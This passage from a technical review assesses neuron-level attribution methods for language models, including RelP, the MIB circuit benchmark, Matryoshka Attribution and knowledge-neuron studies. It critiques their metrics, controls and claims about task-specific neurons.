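The same paper uses RelP to study a question that takes two steps to answer. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. "Texas" doesn't appear in the question, so an input saliency map can't show this step. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found such steps in another model by training a sparse replacement for its MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

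The quantity of interest was the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores. The researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum, which came to 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including a Texas group of two neurons and a "say a capital" group of four.

To test the labels, they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer as the label suggests. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the group labelled "state" had no effect on the top answer.

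The researchers also tested one "say a capital" neuron, from layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

This is some of the best evidence that neuron scores can reveal more than input attribution. The label "Texas" led to a correct prediction about what the model would say without those neurons. Selection weakens the evidence, because nobody explained the other 234 neurons and the researchers chose a separate factor for each group. The single-neuron experiment is more convincing because it applied the same range of factors to every question.

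### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuit tests in different papers are hard to compare because they use different tasks and ablations. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, standardizes both. The benchmark has a public test set for trying out new methods and a private one for its official leaderboard. Its circuit tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

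The benchmark scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the connections between them, rather than individual neurons. All 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's MLP blocks count as one unit for a given prompt. Methods can therefore rank differently here than they do on neurons.

MIB has two measures, both based on faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. Arora and colleagues added RelP to MIB's own results for Llama 3.1, averaged over five tasks:

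| Method | Units | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change | Connections | 0.08 |
| RelP | Connections | 0.08 |
| IG with interpolated inputs (EAP-IG) | Connections | 0.10 |
| IG with interpolated activations | Connections | 0.16 |
| IG with interpolated inputs | Components | 0.41 |
| Gradient times change | Components | 0.45 |
| Random order | – | 0.74 |

Scoring connections instead of components made far more difference than the choice of gradient method. Among the methods that score connections, the single gradient did slightly better than either version of IG, so integrating along a path did not help on average.

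Arora and colleagues report a tie between RelP and gradient times change in their benchmark table, although their main text calls RelP the best method. RelP is alone in first place on only one of the five tasks. They also tried several variants of RelP and reported the best one.

Other researchers submitted methods to a shared task in 2025. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both approaches can be used with any of the scores above.

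### What the benchmark's main measure rewards

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues criticize CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor values at others, and because large circuits dominate the average. CPR tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the units to 100%, but it weights the results by the distance between sizes, so the step from 50% to 100% accounts for half of the score.

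Suppose one method finds a circuit that works perfectly with 1% of the units, and another method needs 10%. For both, the faithfulness is 0 at all smaller sizes tested and 1 at that size and above. The CPRs are 0.99 and 0.93, although the second circuit is ten times larger.

The paper therefore introduces compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the original answer above the answer for the paired input. It averages this rate over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling in size counts equally. The two circuits above would score about 0.72 and 0.38, assuming each ranks the answers correctly when its faithfulness is 1 and incorrectly otherwise.

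The team then re-ran many gradient methods on MIB's components. These are averages over 12 combinations of task and model in the validation set:

| Method | Backward passes per example | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Mean gradient times change | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
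| Conductance | 5 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Mean gradient times change | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Mean gradient times change | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |

A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25, simply because the circuit eventually includes everything.

Integrating along a path helps a lot here, unlike in MIB's results for connections. The number of steps also matters. On indirect object identification with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, five steps gave a CPR of 0.25, no better than chance, while ten steps gave 1.37. Using 30 steps brought no further improvement.

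The paper calls the mean gradient times the change in activation "technically mathematically incorrect" and conductance the correct version. It adds that the two seem to agree closely in practice, and concludes from this that activations probably change at a fairly steady rate along the path.

The two methods have almost the same average score, but individual results differ. On indirect object identification with Llama, conductance scored 0.62 and the mean gradient times change scored 0.39. On addition, conductance scored 0.26 and the mean gradient times change scored 0.48. Both methods used five steps, which is too few according to the rest of the table. Comparing them with ten or more steps, or on neurons, would better test whether conductance is worth using.

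Scoring each component by actually replacing it did no better than the gradient methods. On the test set, its average CPR was 0.15 lower than that of the mean gradient times change with ten steps. A component's effect in an otherwise intact model evidently predicts its value poorly once most of the other components are removed. COAR's results for image classifiers, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

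### Saturated attention and GIM

GIM, from Edin and colleagues (2026), is based on the idea that gradient methods fail on language models largely because attention saturates. On the backward pass only, GIM divides each attention head's token scores by 2 before the softmax, which makes the attention weights less extreme. GIM also freezes the divisor in the normalisation layers and applies the half rule to products, as RelP does.

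In the earlier example with two tokens, gradient times change gave an estimate of −0.001 for the change in attention weight, when the true change was almost −1. Dividing the scores by 2 makes the gradient about 73 times larger, which brings the estimate to −0.07. This is still far too small, but it may be enough to move an important component up the ranking.

GIM matched the mean gradient times change on CPR with a tenth of the backward passes, but was somewhat worse on compactness. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), a relative of RelP, got almost the same results as GIM without changing the softmax. GIM and AttnLRP both let gradients pass through the attention weights and use the half rule there, while RelP blocks those gradients. The half rule may therefore explain more of GIM's success than its treatment of saturation does.

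### Matryoshka Attribution

The methods so far calculate a score from gradients and then test the resulting circuit. Matryoshka Attribution trains the scores on the circuit test itself. Every unit starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a circuit size k at random and a pair of inputs from the training set.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Units with higher scores get higher weights.
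3. Run the model on the original input, but mix each unit's value with its value on the paired input. A weight of 1 keeps the unit's own value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase this preference.

Because the same scores serve for every k, the circuits fit inside one another like Russian dolls.

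The paper proves that the first training step recovers a form of IG. At the start all scores are equal, so with N units each one gets the weight t = k/N. Let a_j(t) be the gradient times change for unit j when every unit has this weight, and let ā(t) be the average over all units. The gradient with respect to the score of unit j is then proportional to t(1 − t)(a_j(t) − ā(t)). Since k is random, t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected score after one step is proportional to

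$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\bigl(a_j(t) - \bar a(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

This is IG, except that the weight 6t(1 − t) is largest in the middle of the path and the method subtracts the average score from every unit. The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking. Choosing k from a different distribution changes the weight, and one distribution makes it constant, as in ordinary IG.

The result holds on average, for a large number of units and for plain gradient descent. The main experiments on MIB use the Adam optimiser, whose first step at its usual setting depends almost entirely on the direction of the gradient rather than its size. The choice of optimiser made little difference on MIB's components, where CPR was 2.00 with plain gradient descent and 2.06 with Adam.

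After the first step, the method takes each gradient with the low-scoring units already partly replaced. Unlike a fixed path, it can therefore learn which units are valuable once the others are gone. Without this learning, the CPR was 1.33, close to the 1.30 of IG with ten steps, so almost all the improvement comes from the later steps.

Arora and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, their method for connections ranked first on the official MIB leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The private test set makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the score averages faithfulness, so it has the problems that the paper describes. A score of 5.6 means that, on average over circuit sizes, the circuit favors the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does.

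Such a circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour rather than reproducing it, partly because the training rewards leaving out whatever works against the answer. On the validation set, the circuits of connections have an average CPR of 6.59, so their average distance from a faithfulness of 1 must be at least 5.6. By MIB's other measure, CMD, they would be much worse than a random order. The method's lead on MIB's components also nearly disappears on compactness, where it scores 0.48 and IG with ten steps scores 0.47.

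### Results on individual neurons

The results most relevant to neuron scores come from the same paper's extension of MIB, which treats each MLP neuron at each token as a unit. The extension uses Llama on four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, including sums with months, weekdays and hours. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
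| Gradient times change | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Mean gradient times change, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained more on small circuits | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The learned scores are about four times as good as the mean gradient times change when measured by CPR. The standard version of the learned scores is slightly worse than the mean gradient times change when measured by compactness, and the version trained on small circuits is slightly better. For finding a small set of neurons that preserves the model's answer, a simple gradient method is therefore nearly as good as a method trained for the task.

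Taking gradients along a path helps to find small circuits of neurons, although it makes no difference to CPR. The benefit is largest in arithmetic, where average compactness rises from 0.34 to 0.52, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.68 on the agreement tasks. Extra computation does not explain the benefit, because the single-gradient method needs less computation per example and could use up to ten times as many examples to compensate. The gradient at one point evidently misses important neurons in some tasks, as the saturation examples suggest.

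The paper reports the same tests on SAE features, where the mean gradient times change had an average compactness of 0.57, compared with 0.60 for neurons. Each figure depends on the share of available units that a circuit uses, and these SAEs have more than twice as many features per layer as the model has neurons. The comparison supports the earlier finding that circuits of neurons need not be larger than circuits of SAE features.

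The neuron tests include neither conductance nor RelP, so they don't show whether conductance would find better neurons than the simpler average, or whether RelP's success on agreement extends to arithmetic. Matryoshka Attribution learns one set of scores for a whole task. It can find neurons that matter for addition in general, but explaining a single answer still requires a method that scores units on that input.

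## Studies that use the scores to find neurons in language models

Circuit tests keep a few high-scoring units and ablate everything else. Many studies of language models do the reverse: they remove a few high-scoring neurons and leave the rest alone. The aim is usually to find the neurons behind some ability or kind of knowledge, such as facts, law or local customs. The usual procedure is:

1. Score every neuron on a set of examples and average the scores.
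2. Select the neurons with the highest averages.
3. Set their activations to zero, or amplify them, and run the model on new examples.
4. Do the same to an equal number of random neurons and compare the effects.

If the selected neurons have a much larger effect than the random ones, they matter more to the task. The score may still have ranked them incorrectly, and they may also matter to other tasks.

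### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced this design in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ...", and took the probability of the correct word as the quantity of interest. They scored each MLP activation with Integrated Gradients, interpolating the activation from zero while keeping the sentence fixed.

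A neuron can score highly on one sentence just because of its wording. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several paraphrases of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on a large share of the paraphrases. This left a handful of neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone changed the probability by only about 1% either way.

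These are large effects for so few neurons, but the first result partly repeats the score, because the exact integral for a single activation equals the effect of setting that activation to zero. Doubling the activation is a more independent test because it goes outside the range the score covers.

Neither test shows that the neurons store a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to grammar and also found neurons that influence grammatical choices, such as "this" or "these" before a noun. They found that edits to facts often failed to carry over to the reversed statement or to synonyms. They call the knowledge neuron thesis an oversimplification at best, and argue that the MLP weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge.

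I think this criticism is right and applies to the whole design. The procedure finds neurons that change an output, and people call them "knowledge neurons" or "grammar neurons" depending on which prompts they used.

### Five later studies

Later studies extended the design from single facts to broad abilities. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons behind knowledge of different countries' customs. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for law and compared three legal benchmarks with tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

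Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* to find out whether language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning depend on different neurons. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons that represent concepts such as hate speech and gender. By contrast, in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) removed high-scoring neurons to make a model more accurate.

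| Study | Models | Score | Neurons changed | Intervention | Compared with | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Six, 8 to 27 billion parameters | Gradient times activation | 4,268 to 14,273 | Masking | Random neurons, ten draws | Accuracy on cultural questions falls by 21 to 30 points |
| Onami and colleagues | Seven, up to 20 billion parameters | Gradient times activation | Top 0.5% (1,305 to 9,338) | Setting to zero | Random neurons | Accuracy falls to nearly zero in most cases |
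| Han and colleagues | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters | Gradient times change between paired inputs | Top 0.1% | Replacing with the value on the paired input | Neurons chosen for other tasks | Accuracy falls by 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains |
| Kavuri and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Ablation of each neuron, measured directly at the output | 1 to 11 | Setting to zero | Seven other scores | Accuracy at identifying men falls from 98% to 5% |
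| Ali and colleagues | Four, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Integrated Gradients on the neuron's weights | 5 to 40% of one layer | Pruning | Random neurons | Accuracy rises on every task |

In the first two studies, "neuron" includes individual entries of the attention heads' query, key and value vectors, as well as values in the MLP.

### A random control is easy to beat

Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and only 50 of them affect some task, all equally. A score selects 50 neurons, including 25 that affect the task. A random set of 50 would include 2.5 of them on average. Removing the selected neurons therefore does ten times as much damage on average as removing random ones, even though half of the selected neurons don't affect the task and half of the neurons that do were missed.

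The test also treats the selected neurons as a group, so reversing their order would not change the result. Removing groups of different sizes gives a little more information. Onami and colleagues found that accuracy fell clearly when they suppressed about 100 to 1,000 neurons but changed little with fewer. This suggests that the damage came from many neurons together rather than from the few at the top of the list.

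The size of the accuracy drop in their study also raises doubts about what the neurons do. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PIQA, the test of physical common sense, from 78.78% to zero. PIQA offers two answers per question, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers in the required form, which could happen even if its common sense were intact.

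The random control shows signs of the same problem. In 19 of the 49 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with random neurons suppressed than with none. Gemma-3-12B's score on the Chinese legal benchmark rose from 28.51% to 51.61%. The suppression probably changed how often the model produced an answer that the scoring program could recognise, since it can't have added legal knowledge.

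Masking did less damage in the cultural study. On four-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the six models' accuracy fell from 58–66% to 32–40%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Masking random neurons lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points on average. Yamamoto and colleagues selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, and tested them on questions about education, family and holidays, so the neurons evidently matter for more than the examples used to find them.

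### Are the neurons specific to the task?

Some neurons may be necessary for every task, for example because they help the model follow instructions. These neurons would score highly on a set of legal questions, and removing them would ruin the model's legal answers, even though they aren't specific to law. Researchers have to test the selected neurons on other tasks to rule this out.

Onami and colleagues did this for all seven of their tasks. In three models, suppressing the neurons for one task had little effect on the others. In the two Qwen models, it reduced accuracy on nearly all tasks to about zero. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 behaved similarly, except with the neurons for mathematics and, in Olmo's case, for one of the legal tests.

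They then removed from each list the neurons that appeared in the lists for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B, these were 316 of the 5,529 selected neurons. Suppressing the remaining neurons for one task had little effect on the others in all seven models, so a small share of the selected neurons had caused most of the damage to other tasks.

This is good evidence that the remaining neurons are specific to a benchmark, but not necessarily to its subject, because each benchmark also has its own prompt format and typical length. Neurons specific to law should at least affect all three legal benchmarks, but the paper reports only a weak tendency of this kind, in three models. In several models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense.

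The cultural study handles format more carefully. Yamamoto and colleagues also scored each neuron on prompts with the same instructions and answer options but no question, and subtracted the result. This lowers the scores of neurons that only help with multiple-choice tests. In Gemma-3-12B, skipping the subtraction gave a smaller set of neurons but more damage to performance on general tasks. Accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 79.71% in the original model to 75.10% with the subtraction and 70.13% without it.

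They used a second filter because every question named a country. To find neurons that merely handle country names, they wrote short passages with questions whose answer was a country named in the text, and excluded the neurons with the top 1% of scores on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B normally answers such questions perfectly. Masking the "cultural" neurons lowered its accuracy to zero without the filter, but only to 96% with it. Some of the neurons that scored high on questions about culture were therefore ones the model needs just to read a country's name from a passage.

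Even with both filters, the neurons were less specific in Llama than in the other five models. In those five, masking them lowered common-sense accuracy by 2 to 10 points, much less than it lowered cultural accuracy. In Llama, it lowered common-sense accuracy by 25 points and cultural accuracy by 28. Some of the common-sense questions depend on culture, according to the paper, but that can hardly explain such a large fall in only one model. Llama also dropped to chance on a test of whether a sentence answers a question. I would not call the neurons found in Llama cultural.

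The results for individual countries are more convincing. The team selected neurons whose scores were unusually high for one country compared with the other 15 cultures, masked them, and ranked the cultures by how much accuracy each lost. For all eight countries tested, masking a country's neurons reduced accuracy most for that country, on average across the models. Masking the neurons for Mexico affected Mexico most and Spain second. This comparison largely controls for question format, because the questions have the same form for every culture. There were exceptions, such as the Indonesian neurons in Llama, where masking affected every culture.

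### Paired inputs and separate abilities

Han and colleagues' score compares each example with a partner that has a different correct answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so a neuron that is equally active on both gets a score of zero. This may explain why the selected neurons were specific from the start, while the legal study had to remove shared neurons afterwards.

Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The team then tested every pair of different tasks, 2,070 in all, by ablating the neurons for one and measuring accuracy on the other:

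| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This comparison is more demanding than one with random neurons, because the neurons for another task also have high scores and so presumably matter for something. If the score only found generally important neurons, the two columns would be similar.

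The intervention could exaggerate the separation, though, because it replaces each activation with its value on the target task's paired input. If the target task needs a neuron whose activation is the same on both inputs, the replacement changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which do not have this weakness, so the separation is probably real.

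Another possible explanation is vocabulary, since social reasoning tasks mention people and feelings while physical reasoning tasks mention objects. To check this, the researchers repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can represent these words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. However, GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models, so it may differ from them for other reasons.

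### Concept neurons

*NEAT* finds neurons for a concept without using gradients. It averages the model's final-layer representations of many examples and feeds the average back in as if it were a word. It then ablates each neuron in turn and measures the change in the log-probabilities of words related to the concept. The measurement skips all later layers, so it covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output.

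Kavuri and colleagues removed ten neurons from GPT-2 large and had it predict the last token of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct token fell to 0.000005, and they conclude that the neurons are strongly associated with hate speech. But a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give the correct token a probability of 0.00002. The model did worse than that on all ten sentences, which suggests that it had stopped working properly. Running it on ten ordinary sentences would have shown whether it had, but the paper reports neither that test nor a control that removes randomly chosen neurons.

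The experiment on gender does include a comparison. The model had to identify whether a short biography described a man or a woman:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Each set affects only one gender, but this is weaker evidence of specificity than it seems. The test compares the total probability of masculine words with that of feminine words and takes the larger as the answer. Anything that lowers the masculine total makes the model answer "woman" more often, which can only help its accuracy for women. The scoring method itself therefore pushes accuracy for men and women in opposite directions. The result does show that a few neurons strongly affect the balance between "he" and "she", which is a narrower claim than saying that they represent gender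 stereotypes.

A third test used 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. The original model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs, and removing 11 male neurons reduced this to 50.3%. A perfectly balanced model would score 50%, but a badly damaged model might also score about 50% by choosing at random.

### When removing high-scoring neurons helps

Ali and colleagues start from the idea that some influential neurons implement shortcuts that worked on the training data but mislead the model on a new task. They score each neuron by how much it raises the model's highest output score, whether or not the answer with that score is correct. They then prune the top-scoring neurons in a single layer.

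Accuracy rose on every task tested. Llama 3.1 8B went from 75.19% to 82.35% on yes/no questions, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 42.53% to 52.85% on a five-way sentiment test. Random pruning made almost no difference. The test questions were separate from the examples used for pruning, and five different random choices of those examples gave similar results on the yes/no task.

The gains look real, but they are weaker evidence for the score than they seem. The method tries every layer at several pruning rates and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on ten labelled examples. With 32 layers and eight rates, that is 256 combinations. The paper doesn't report whether random pruning used the same search. In 12 of the 18 results for the three newer models, random pruning left the accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, which would be surprising if it had removed a substantial part of a layer.

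One of their own results also fits poorly with the shortcut explanation. Examples that the model gets wrong should be the best place to find neurons that push it towards wrong answers, but these examples gave the smallest improvement on yes/no questions, to 79.81%, compared with 85.25% for examples that the model got right. The researchers suggest that errors have many causes besides shortcuts. Pruning might instead correct a general preference for one of the answers, which ten labelled examples might be enough to detect. The researchers didn't test the pruned models on other tasks, so we don't know what else the neurons did.

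### Did anyone check the ranking?

Onami and colleagues describe the knowledge neuron score as an adaptation of conductance, although it interpolates the activation instead of the input. Like Yamamoto and colleagues, they used a single gradient instead of averaging gradients along the path, to save computation. Neither group checked whether the two methods select the same neurons. They might not, because in tests by Arora and colleagues, averaging gradients along a path found smaller circuits of neurons than a single gradient did, especially for arithmetic.

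Ali and colleagues kept the path integral but apparently didn't compute it with their published formula. That formula scales the weights of one neuron at a time, which would require separate passes for each neuron, but they report scoring all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in 4.68 seconds per example. That speed is plausible only if their code scales many neurons together, which gives different scores. They don't compare the result with a single gradient either.

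The single-gradient studies also use the probability P of the correct answer as the quantity of interest. For a one-token answer, the softmax contributes a factor of P(1 − P) to the gradient, which gives little weight to examples on which the model is nearly certain. Yamamoto and colleagues multiply each score by P because they consider confident answers more reliable. The combined factor, P²(1 − P), is largest at P = 2/3 and falls to about a fifteenth of that at P = 0.99. Above 2/3, more confident answers therefore get less weight, which is the opposite of what they intended.

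The study compares different ways of combining a neuron's scores over the tokens of a prompt. Its own method takes the maximum. One alternative takes the mean, and another multiplies the neuron's incoming weights by their gradients. These two alternatives are nearly the same score. The study defines a neuron's value as the weighted sum of its inputs, so multiplying the weights by their gradients gives the sum of gradient times activation over all tokens, which is the mean times the number of tokens.

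| How the scores were combined (Gemma-3-12B) | Accuracy on cultural questions after masking |
|---|---|
| No masking | 64.22% |
| Random neurons | 63.57% |
| Mean over tokens | 59.50% |
| Weights times their gradients | 56.54% |
| Maximum over tokens | 37.93% |

The maximum's success is surprising. Masking a neuron affects it at every token, so the first-order estimate of the effect is the sum over tokens, and the two scores based on the sum or mean should work best. If a neuron scores +3 on one token and −3 on another, the estimated effect of removing it is zero, but its maximum is 3. The maximum may work better because large effects that cancel in the estimate don't cancel when the model runs without thousands of neurons. The researchers suggest instead that only some tokens carry cultural information, so averaging hides it. They also developed their selection thresholds with the maximum,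 which may have favoured it. Whatever the reason, the maximum doesn't succeed by accurately estimating the effect of ablation.

Choices like these can also affect where the important neurons seem to be. The cultural study found most of them in the MLP layers of all six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But it selected the top 1% of MLP neurons and only the top 0.2% of attention neurons, based on a preliminary experiment with Gemma. In Gemma-3-12B, these percentages select about nine MLP neurons for every attention neuron before filtering, whatever their scores. The legal study ranked all neurons together and found the important ones concentrated in the attention queries and keys of the same Llama model. The study suggests that long, complex prompts rely on different components, but the difference in selection could explain at least part of the disagreement.

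Kavuri and colleagues compared their score with seven others, none of which uses gradients. The best of the seven, which selects neurons from a single sentence, left an average probability of 0.100 on the correct token, compared with 0.000005 for *NEAT*. The average log-probabilities were close, at −10.9 for that method and −12.2 for *NEAT*. Its two averages are about what one would get if it did as much damage as *NEAT* to nine of the ten sentences and none to the other.

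Comparing a single gradient with a path on the same neurons would not take much computing time. Scoring took Yamamoto and colleagues up to four hours per model, on one GPU for all but the largest model, so a ten-step path might take up to about 40 hours. It would be most informative to remove the neurons that only one of the two methods selects, since removing all the selected neurons could give similar results just because the lists overlap.
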